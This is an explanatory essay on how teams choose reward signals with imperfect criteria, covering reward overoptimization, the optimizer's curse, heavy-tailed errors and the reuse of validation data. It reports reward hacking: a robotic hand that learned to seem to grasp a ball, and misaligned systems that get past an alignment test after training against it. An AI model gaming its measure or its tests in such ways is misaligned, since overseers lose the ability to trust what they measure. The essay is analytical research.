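# Second-order proxies: choosing which reward signal to trust, and where the regress of criteria ends

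## Choosing a reward signal by means of another imperfect measure

Developers train many AI systems to raise a score. For a chatbot, the score often comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer; for a coding system, it may be the share of tests that the code passes. Any such score is a proxy, an approximation of what the developers want. Usually several scores would be suitable, so the developers choose among them using another measure, which is also an approximation. This measure is called a second-order proxy because it approximates how good the other proxies are.

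The further measure may not be safe from the distortions of training, even though the system trains only on the score and never on the measure used to choose it.

### Three reward models and 500 comparisons

Suppose a team is building a chatbot. It has shown people pairs of answers to the same question, recorded which answer they preferred, and trained three reward models, A, B and C, on these comparisons. A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number, which is higher for answers people would probably prefer. To choose among the three, the team takes 500 comparisons that were not used in training and counts how often each model gives the preferred answer the higher number. The rate is 68% for A, 71% for B and 74% for C, so the team picks C and trains the chatbot to produce answers that C scores higher.

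The team's figures are invented but typical. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported validation accuracies between 60% and 75% for their reward models, and said that human annotators usually agree with each other at rates in the same range. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes almost exactly the team's comparison, with three reward models of increasing size that agreed with human judgement on 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of a held-out set.

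The *target* is what the team wants from the chatbot, which no available measure captures exactly. A *proxy* is any measurable quantity that stands in for the target. C's score is the *reward signal*, the proxy that the chatbot learns to raise. The agreement rate on the 500 comparisons is the *selection criterion*, the proxy the team used to choose that signal. The 500 comparisons form a *validation set*, which is data used to choose among candidates. For an unbiased estimate of how good C is, the team needs a separate *test set* of comparisons that it doesn't use to make any choices.

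Human labels can also serve as an *anchor*, a fixed set of labels or checkable outcomes that the chatbot cannot change and that the team compares its reward models against. The 500 labels qualify for now, but they would no longer qualify if the team refreshed them with labels from users whose taste the chatbot had already shaped.

The levels stack up like this (a *policy* is the system whose behaviour the training changes):

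| Level | In the example | What the team checks it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The chatbot | Reward model C's score |
| Reward signal | Reward model C | Agreement with the 500 comparisons |
| Selection criterion | Agreement with the 500 comparisons | A second look by experts, or experience after release |
| Whatever vouches for the criterion | The experts, or the record after release | An open question |

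The bottom row is where the regress begins, since anyone can ask why the experts deserve trust.

### What happens when training pushes on a proxy

The usual name for the danger is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original statement that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it as a means of control. The looser popular version is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

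With reward models the effect is called reward overoptimization, and the classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels are expensive, the researchers replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

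They optimized the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a search favours high scores on a measure. Gao and colleagues tracked it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized system's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With $d$ for the square root of that divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

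$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how fast the improvement wears away. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\beta \log d$ replaces $\beta d$ in the bracket. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

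Which reward model is best depends on how hard the team plans to optimize against it. For example, with made-up coefficients, one model might have $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and another $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At $d = 1$, the first gives the better chatbot, with a score of 0.75 against 0.70. At $d = 3$, it gives a much worse one, with 0.75 against 1.50. An agreement rate is a single number measured before any optimization, so it cannot show where two such curves cross.

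Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain why the curve turns down. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both the true score and the noise are normally distributed. Then each point of proxy gain brings a fixed fraction of a point of true gain. That fraction is the variance of the true score divided by the total variance. If the true score and the noise have equal variances, the chatbot's true score rises half as much as its reward model score, and further optimization always raises it more.

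For the true score to fall, another mechanism has to be involved. The most likely is the one Manheim and Garrabrant call "extremal", in which optimization carries the system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the chatbot will then keep adding words long after they have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies do this in other experiments, and they attribute most of the downturn to extremal failures. Manheim and Garrabrant add two further mechanisms. An intervention can break the causal link between measure and goal, as when a teacher changes the grades, or an agent with goals of its own can deliberately manipulate the measure.

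The 2022 models were small by today's standards, but the basic result has held up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons behind each proxy from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the true gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the team allows. Once $K$ reaches about $\log M$, further optimization brings no gain and risks doing harm. More data moves that point slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The experimental results closely matched the predicted dependence on $M$.

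Overoptimization can also be reduced. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores. This practically eliminated the downturn under best-of-n sampling, even with a quarter of the training labels flipped. Under reinforcement learning, getting the same result also required a small penalty on divergence.

All of these researchers could see when the true score started to fall because they had built a gold model to measure it. The chatbot team has only its 500 comparisons, so it cannot track the true score this way.

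### Whether the pressure can reach the criterion

The chatbot trains on C's score. It never sees the 500 comparisons and isn't trained to do better on them. So it is reasonable to expect Goodhart's law to make the reward signal unreliable but not the criterion. If so, the team could always use the criterion to find out what went wrong. The central question is whether optimizing the reward signal can still make the criterion unreliable.

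When it does, the result is *leakage*, meaning that the criterion's score rises faster than the target because the process being judged has been optimized, directly or indirectly, against the criterion. Leakage can happen in three ways.

- **Chance errors.** Picking the highest agreement rate favours whichever reward model happened to be lucky on these particular 500 comparisons.
- **Shared errors.** If C and the human labellers have the same weakness, say for confident prose, then a chatbot that exploits the weakness in C will look good to the labellers too.
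- **Direct influence.** The chatbot, or anyone with a stake in its success, may change the criterion itself or the people who supply it.

The first route is Manheim and Garrabrant's noise mechanism applied one level up, and it requires no intelligence or intent. Direct influence covers their causal and adversarial cases. Gao and colleagues cite a mild and familiar example of direct influence, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. The people giving the feedback were the final authority in that experiment, and the hand's behaviour misled them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a set-up cannot detect this kind of failure if it treats a gold model's judgement as correct by definition.

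A criterion can also mislead without any pressure on it, because it measures the wrong thing. The team wants a reward model that will train a good chatbot, but it measured how well each model predicts labels on existing answers. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that the two are related, since reward models with equal validation loss seemed to hold up about equally well under optimization.

Later work is less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two types of judge, or language model that grades outputs. One type gave only a verdict on which of two stories was better, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with held-out labels at every size tested. Yet story-writing policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. A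 reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version from the same training run at 82.3%.

This result calls for caution because the two types of judge differed in training method as well as format, and the ratings came from a gold model that was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family, so they may have been biased towards verdict-only judges. When the researchers had a different model compare the resulting stories for two of the settings, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Still, the gap makes sense. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people have collected and badly wrong in exactly the regions that optimization leads to. The team's B, at 71%, might well train a better chatbot than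 C.

Agreement rates can still be useful. Skywork-Reward-V2 also reports training results, in which the policy trained with one of the new reward models beat policies trained with an older baseline.

### The same problem in hiring and product testing

This also happens outside AI. An employer with three possible entrance exams might keep the one whose scores best predict how supervisors later rate the people hired. Here the exam is the reward signal, the supervisors' ratings are the criterion, and good work is the target.

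Supervisors' performance ratings are the most widely used criterion in work psychology, according to *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019), but they are noisy. Two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at about 0.61 when collected for research and only 0.45 when used for decisions such as promotion or pay. This is partly because supervisors have their own purposes, such as motivating staff or keeping relations smooth.

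Supervisors' ratings are biased as well as noisy. Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, list studies in which height and facial attractiveness influenced the ratings. They also cite a study of salespeople in which general cognitive ability correlated 0.40 with supervisors' ratings and 0.04 with actual sales. Sales figures are an imperfect measure too, since a good territory helps, but a gap that wide suggests that an employer who chose an exam because it predicted supervisors' ratings could learn very little from it about who sells.

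The other case comes from online business. A company that tests a change to its product usually cares about a long-term outcome, such as whether users keep coming back, but it has to decide within weeks. So it decides on a short-term metric, and it can choose that metric by looking at past experiments in which it eventually measured both. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, worked out how to do this well and tried the method on 307 past experiments from an industrial recommendation system. They define the quality of a short-term metric as the correlation between its *measured* effect in a new experiment and the *true* effect on the long-term outcome:

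$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{correlation of the true effects}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise variance} / \text{variance of the metric's true effects}}}$$

The numerator is a fixed property of the metric, but the noise variance shrinks as the experiment gets larger. So the best metric depends on the experiment in which the company will use it.

Suppose metric X has a true correlation of 0.8 with the long-term outcome and metric Y has one of 0.5, but X is much noisier. In a small experiment, X has a variance ratio of 8 and scores 0.27, while Y has a ratio of 0.5 and scores 0.41. With a hundred times as many users, both ratios fall a hundredfold, and X scores 0.77 to Y's 0.50. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. As experiments grew, their best weighted mix of metrics shifted towards the noisier but better-aligned ones. On experiments held out from the fitting, the mix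 reached a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining the same metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric.

The past experiments are also an imperfect guide, because the company observes only a noisy estimate of the true long-term effect. In this corpus, the noise in many short-term metrics correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term one, so anyone who compares the measured effects naively mistakes shared noise for agreement. In a deliberately exaggerated synthetic example from the same work, the true effects correlate at 0.2, but the settings imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the measured effects. The method corrects for this by estimating the noise separately.

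The method cannot correct for a change in the kind of experiment, because it assumes that new experiments come from the same population as the old ones. That assumption would fail if product teams began designing features to lift the chosen metric. The chatbot team makes a similar assumption when it trusts its 500 comparisons, and training the chatbot against C would directly break it.

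## What a single noisy choice among reward signals costs

The chatbot team has used its 500 comparisons only once, to pick reward model C, and no chatbot has trained on C yet. Even so, C's agreement rate of 74% is probably too high, because the team picked C for its high rate, which could be partly due to luck.

### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a team has $K$ candidate reward signals. Signal $j$ has a true worth $U_j$, which is how good a chatbot it would train, and a criterion score $S_j = U_j + e_j$, where $e_j$ is the error. The team adopts the signal with the highest score. Let the true worths follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and let the errors be independent of them and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The rule is then the same as for a noisy reward model's scores, and a signal that scores $s$ has an expected true worth of

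$$E[U \mid S = s] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\, s$$

The formula also applies to the winner, because the scores alone determine which signal wins. Once the team knows every score, it learns nothing more about $U_j$ from seeing that signal $j$ came first.

With ten signals and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, the highest score averages 2.18, but the winner's true worth averages half that, 1.09. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, but their paper understated it because of a simulation error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported. With three options whose true values lie one unit apart, and noise of one unit, the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average; the 2006 paper gave 0.22. The shortfall is 0.85 if the options are equally good and 0.07 if they lie three units apart, in which case the best option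 wins 98% of the time.

The curse affects the estimate more than the decision. If every score is equally noisy, the formula shrinks them all by the same fraction and keeps their order, so the signal with the highest score is still the best choice. In the example with ten signals, a random pick would be worth 0 on average and a perfect pick 1.54, so the noisy choice gets about 71% of the possible benefit. With 1,000 signals, the winner's score rises to 4.58 and its true worth to 2.29, which roughly doubles both the disappointment and the benefit.

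Shrinking scores toward the average can change their order when some are noisier than others. Suppose reward models of a certain kind have true agreement rates averaging 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. One scores 74% on 100 comparisons and another scores 73% on 1,000. Their shrunken estimates are 70.7% and 72.0%, so the team should choose the second model despite its lower score. Smith and Winkler propose ranking the options by such adjusted estimates.

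The correction for reward model C is modest. If comparable reward models average 71% with a standard deviation of 3 points, C's 74% on 500 comparisons shrinks to about 73%. Companies that test product changes face the same bias. Mudd and colleagues (2025) point out that a company overestimates the effects of its changes if it selects and evaluates them using the same experiments, and that the bias is worst when the experiments are noisy and the true effects are small.

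### Two reward signals and a few hundred labels

To see what a wrong choice costs, take two reward signals whose scores correlate 0.8 and 0.7 with the true quality of answers. If everything is normally distributed, a signal with correlation $\rho$ puts a random pair of answers in the right order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

That makes 79.5% for the better signal and 74.7% for the worse one. If their errors are independent and the team tests both on the same comparisons, it will pick the worse signal about 19% of the time with 100 labels and less than 3% of the time with 500.

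The team then uses its chosen signal for best-of-16 sampling. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer's expected true quality is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean with the better signal ($0.8 \times 1.77$) and 1.24 with the worse. A wrong choice therefore lowers expected quality by about 0.18 standard deviations. Multiplying by the chance of a wrong choice gives an expected loss of 0.03 standard deviations with 100 labels and 0.005 with 500.

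The loss is small partly because both signals were good. However noisy the labels, the team ends up with one of the two, and even the worse one improves the answers a lot. A choice from a fixed list can never do worse than the worst item on it. A search that writes new reward functions has no such limit, since it can produce signals that nobody would have put on a list. How bad the worst item is also depends on how the team will use the signal. A reward model that does well in best-of-16 sampling may be the worst on the list after a long run of reinforcement learning.

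Real reward models fit the normal calculation only roughly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. The proxies' accuracy had a rank correlation with the quality of the resulting answers of 0.75 under best-of-1,280 sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could behave quite differently. With one gold model the true score hardly dropped under heavy selection, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

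Independent normal noise cannot explain this, nor could it explain the downturn that Gao and colleagues saw. With such noise, the agreement rate would determine how much of the proxy's gain is real, which would be 64% for the better of the two signals above and 49% for the worse.

### How much one choice can take from the validation data

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on the winner's disappointment that holds for any way of choosing:

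$$\text{expected bias} \le \sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in each score, which must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. $I$ is the mutual information between the scores and the choice, which is roughly how much chance variation in the data determined the choice. A team that chooses on one half of its data and evaluates on the other has $I = 0$ and no bias. A single choice among $K$ candidates has $I$ at most $\ln K$.

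For an agreement rate measured on 500 comparisons, $\sigma$ is at most 2.24 percentage points, so choosing among three reward models inflates the winner's measured rate by at most 3.3 points on average. With 1,000 reward models the limit is 8.3 points, so having more than 300 times as many candidates raises it less than threefold.

The limit is even lower when one candidate is clearly ahead, because the choice would be the same on almost any data. For the two signals with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, the limit is 4.9 points with 100 labels and 1.1 points with 500. Most of that drop comes from the smaller noise, and the rest from the better signal being chosen nearly every time. Russo and Zou also show that a team can lower the bias by adding randomness to its choice, although it will then pick the best candidate less often if the signal is of moderate strength.

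Choosing one of three models takes at most 1.6 bits of information from the 500 validation labels, whereas a neural network trained on those labels could memorize all 500 bits. The limit on the bias would then be 59 points, which rules out nothing, since even a network that scores 100% on the memorized labels and does no better than chance on new comparisons has a bias of 50 points. This difference in information is the main reason one choice exerts so much less pressure than training. Repeated choices on the same data fall between the two, because each further look can take more information.

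Selection also has to draw a rare answer by luck, while training can work up to it gradually. Best-of-n sampling shifts a system's distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 draws and reaches 10 at about 60,000. If one answer in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model, best-of-n sampling needs around a million draws to find one. Reinforcement learning may find one much sooner if some more common answers exploit the flaw a little, because each update can make those answers more likely and later updates can build on them.

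### Selecting with a test and training against it

The difference between selecting and training also matters for safety tests. Suppose a developer has a list of methods for training an aligned system, meaning one that really pursues what its developers want, and only one method in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned systems pass. Out of 100 systems, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A developer who picks methods at random and discards each system that fails therefore ends up with an aligned system half the time, after five or six attempts on average.

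The alternative of penalizing the system during training whenever it fails the test might not produce more aligned systems. If a misaligned system that fails the test needs only a tiny change in its weights to pass, the easiest way for training to remove the penalty is to make that change and leave the rest of the system as it was. Nearly every system then passes, but only about 10% are aligned, as before. Unlike the 50%, which follows from Bayes' rule, the 10% depends on an assumption about what training does, which is plausible if the test is easy to get around.

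*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, shows that training can make a diagnostic score useless. The researchers trained a model on a reward for surface features of legal writing. They also designed a score to reveal when the model was overdoing those features. Before training, this score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 among both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, almost every answer scored about 0.99 and almost every answer was wrong, so the score couldn't be used to choose between answers. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, and to zero on nine of them.

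Selecting with a test does not help much if good candidates are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, then only 2% of those that pass are aligned. Using several weak tests could help if their errors were independent. With six such tests, about 39% of the systems that passed all of them would be aligned. But tests that the same people build on the same ideas about what misalignment looks like will probably miss the same systems.

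The candidates also need to differ from one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every method on the list works, and otherwise it is hard and none does. A developer who keeps going until some system passes now gets an aligned one only 10% of the time, because in the hard case a misaligned system eventually passes. Here the early failures are informative. If the first system passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, but if it fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance. A developer who ignores the failures will be far too confident. In the model of reward signals, this corresponds to $\tau = 0$, where the candidates are all equally good and choosing among them gains nothing.

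There is also a case for training on the test. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\text{odds of alignment after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{pass rate if aligned}}{\text{pass rate if misaligned}}$$

Training on the test usually pushes the last fraction towards 1, but it may also raise the odds that a system is aligned before it is tested. If training raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would still have a 60% chance of getting an aligned system, compared with 50% from selection. This could happen if the developer trains on the test early, while the system is too weak to fake its answers and its aims are still forming. Selection can also require several training runs. In the original example, 82% of systems fail, so a developer who can afford only one run will usually be left with a system that failed.

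So holding the test back from training is better only if training on it would damage the test more than it would improve the systems. Late in training, if a capable system can easily get around the test, the damage seems likely to be much greater than the improvement. The developer would do better still to use the failures to decide which methods to drop, although that means using the same test repeatedly.

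### When selection does as much harm as training

None of this makes selection gentle by nature. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compared selection with changes to a model's weights and to its prompts, using an example small enough to calculate exactly. A system has five possible outputs, and two flawed proxies score them:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
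|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without optimization, the average true quality is 0.31. Under best-of-n sampling with proxy A, it rises to a peak of 0.68 at eight draws. With more draws, the rare outputs d and e start to appear, and they are selected because proxy A scores them highest. Average quality is below 0.31 by 87 draws and close to 0.10 by 4,096.

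Wahi's stand-in for training the weights can shift probability freely among the five outputs. It peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting Wahi tried, so selection ended up lower than this stand-in did. That ranking reflects where each search stopped, since the stand-in for training would also put all the probability on e if pushed far enough. The stand-in for prompts can shift probability only along one fixed feature of the outputs, so it cannot concentrate entirely on e and ends at 0.60.

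With proxy B, the flaw affects the most common output, so selection immediately lowers true quality, from 0.31 to 0.18 with two draws and to 0.05 with four. The restricted prompt method ends at 0.04. A method that moves the system only a little is therefore no safer when the flaw is close to what the system already produces. Wahi also describes a production system where a prompt change raised the pass rate given by an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

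Wahi also gives a general limit, with the same square-root form as Russo and Zou's. If the proxy's errors span a range $M$, then moving the system by a KL divergence of $D$ can widen the gap between proxy and true quality by at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$. For two draws with proxy B, this limit is 0.27, and the gap actually grows by 0.23. The system can therefore lose nearly half its quality even when the limit on the extra error is small.

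The example is about selecting answers, but it also applies to selecting reward signals. Suppose one reward model in 200 is like output e, with the highest agreement rate but a bad effect on the chatbot. A list of three candidates has a 1.5% chance of including such a model, and a list of 1,000 has a chance of over 99%. If the list includes one, selection by agreement rate will pick it. The fixed-list bound still holds, but the worst item on a long list can be very bad. If the flaw is in a common kind of reward model, as with proxy B, even three candidates are too many.

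The result of selection depends on how the score relates to quality among the candidates that selection favours. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a precise version of this for selecting the best of $k$ outputs. It calls a score "misalignment-increasing" if outputs with higher scores are at least as likely to be misaligned as those with lower scores. With such a score, drawing more candidates never lowers the chance that the selected output is misaligned.

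### Errors with heavy tails

In the normal model, a very high score always indicates above-average worth, though by less than the score suggests. This can fail if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed what happens when a selector keeps only candidates above a threshold and raises the threshold without limit. If the errors are independent of true worth and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected worth of the remaining candidates falls back to the average of the whole population. If the errors instead have a light enough tail, and true worth has no upper limit, the expected worth grows without limit.

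When errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is most likely the result of a single very large error. As a rough illustration, suppose the candidates' true worths have a standard deviation of 1 and their scores are exact, except that one candidate in 100 gets 10 extra points by mistake. The best-scoring of ten candidates is then worth 1.39 on average, but the best-scoring of 100 is worth only 1.09, because there is a 63% chance that the longer list contains at least one of these errors. In the normal model, a longer list always helped. With a truly heavy tail, longer lists keep producing larger errors, so the benefit of picking the top score eventually disappears.

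Heavy tails also undermine the limits based on information, because Russo and Zou's formula requires light tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward has a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by very rarely producing an answer with an extreme reward. Developers commonly penalize divergence to keep a system close to its starting point, but the penalty on these policies would be very small.

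It is unclear how often this happens. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and the scores looked light-tailed. For one model, they also searched directly for texts with extreme rewards and found none high enough to matter. But they did not cover every possible text, and the reward models were small.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either, because they may depend on true worth. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which middling candidates, with worth between −1 and 1, get large normal errors and all the others get none. The score is right on average at every level of worth. But the highest scores all go to middling candidates, so the winner's worth stays below about 1 however strong the selection. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall with reward models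 whose errors seem to be light-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what dependence does in the normal case. If true worth has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and the two have covariance $c$, then the winner's expected worth is its score times

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

With $c = 0$ this is the formula for the optimizer's curse. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that $a$ is larger than $b$, so the fraction is always positive and selection always helps. The fraction can be negative if the errors vary more than the true worths and tend to be higher for worse candidates. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, for example, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score means a quarter of a point less true worth. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the least valuable candidates have the largest errors. Harder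 selection then drives the true worth down to its minimum, whereas independent errors would only return it to the average.

The sampling error in the chatbot team's agreement rates cannot have a heavy tail, because a rate always lies between 0% and 100%. Reward model C's scores for single answers are not bounded this way.

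## What happens when the same validation data are used again and again

The chatbot team's 500 comparisons remain almost as reliable a test after the team uses them once to choose among three reward models. But suppose the team then tries to improve reward model C by repeatedly changing its training data, measuring the agreement rate on the same 500 comparisons, and using the result to decide what to try next. After a few hundred rounds, C depends on many accidental features of those comparisons, even though the team never trained it on them. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*, because each new question depends on the answers to earlier ones.

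If the team writes down all $k$ candidates before it sees any scores, it still makes only a single choice, and the largest error among their agreement rates on $n$ comparisons grows roughly as $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$, as before. If earlier scores can shape later candidates, the error can grow as

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the first quantity by 22% and more than triples the second.

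### Scoring 71% by guessing

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that reaches the faster rate. They had machine learning competitions in mind, where participants submit predicted labels and a public leaderboard shows how many are right. Against the chatbot team's 500 comparisons, the attack would go like this:

1. Guess at random which answer people preferred in each comparison. Repeat this to get $k$ complete lists of guesses.
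2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Discard the lists that got fewer than half the comparisons right.
4. For each comparison, take a majority vote among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

The lists that survive step 3 are correct about 51.7% of the time, slightly better than chance. The vote adds up these small advantages, while the random errors mostly cancel out. With 500 lists, the vote scores about 71%, the same as reward model B, but on new comparisons it would be right half the time.

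| Random lists submitted | Best single list scores | Majority vote scores | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 78% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 58% | 96% | 50% |

Only the final submission depends on any scores, so one adaptive step is enough to overfit the validation data. Picking the best of 500 lists uses at most 9 bits of information about the labels, whereas deciding separately whether to keep each list can use up to 500 bits.

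Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard that worked like the one at Kaggle, a company that hosts competitions. The leaderboard used 4,000 labels and gave the vote a strongly inflated score. On another 8,000 labels that the leaderboard didn't use, the vote did no better than chance. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works even with rounding as coarse as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. That is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels and 4.5 for 500.

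A team can follow the same steps without meaning to, though from a better starting point, if it trains many versions of a reward model with different random seeds and averages those that did best on the validation data.

### Revealing less with each answer

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, keeps track of the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

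With a margin of 2 points, the best score can improve only about 50 times, no matter how many submissions a participant makes. A short list of those improvements therefore contains everything the participant has learned about the labels. Blum and Hardt used this to prove that the leaderboard's error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so it grows at most logarithmically with the number of submissions.

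Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the current best. For two reward models that disagree on 20% of the 500 comparisons, this would be 2 points. Random guessing doesn't work against it, because each new best score makes the next improvement less likely. They also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own, so honest participants would have lost very little.

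The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far, so the team would not find out how good its rejected candidates were. Blum and Hardt had to give up accurate scores for every candidate because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can use $n$ validation examples to accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptively chosen questions.

The Ladder is also weaker when one participant controls several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to the number of those accounts. AI agents that work in parallel and share their findings would act like separate accounts if each had its own Ladder, so the developer should give them one Ladder with a common best score.

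*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a different defence, the reusable holdout. The algorithm compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout, which is another name for the validation set. If the two are close, say within 4 points, it returns the training score, which the team already knows. If they are further apart, the candidate has overfitted the training data, so the algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

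The noise, some of which is also added to the threshold, limits how much any single example can affect the answers. Dwork and colleagues borrowed this idea from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about its members. They proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than the square of that size.

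The test of the reusable holdout algorithm used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst picked attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The reusable holdout prevented this overfitting, and its reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. When 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the labels, the analyst could still find a good classifier using the reusable holdout.

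The chatbot team can't get the formal guarantee in practice. With the constants in the proof, the team would need about 1.4 million holdout examples to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments, and those settings worked but didn't carry the guarantee.

### Milder results with human researchers

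The attack is a worst case, and two large studies from 2019 found much less damage in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had been using to compare models for almost a decade. They built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, including the image source and labelling instructions.

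Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the models with the highest original scores tended to lose the least. On ImageNet, the new accuracy closely followed

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

For CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so each point gained on the old test images came with an average gain of 1.69 points on the new ones. If a decade of progress had come from fitting the old images, the gain on the new ones would have been less than one point.

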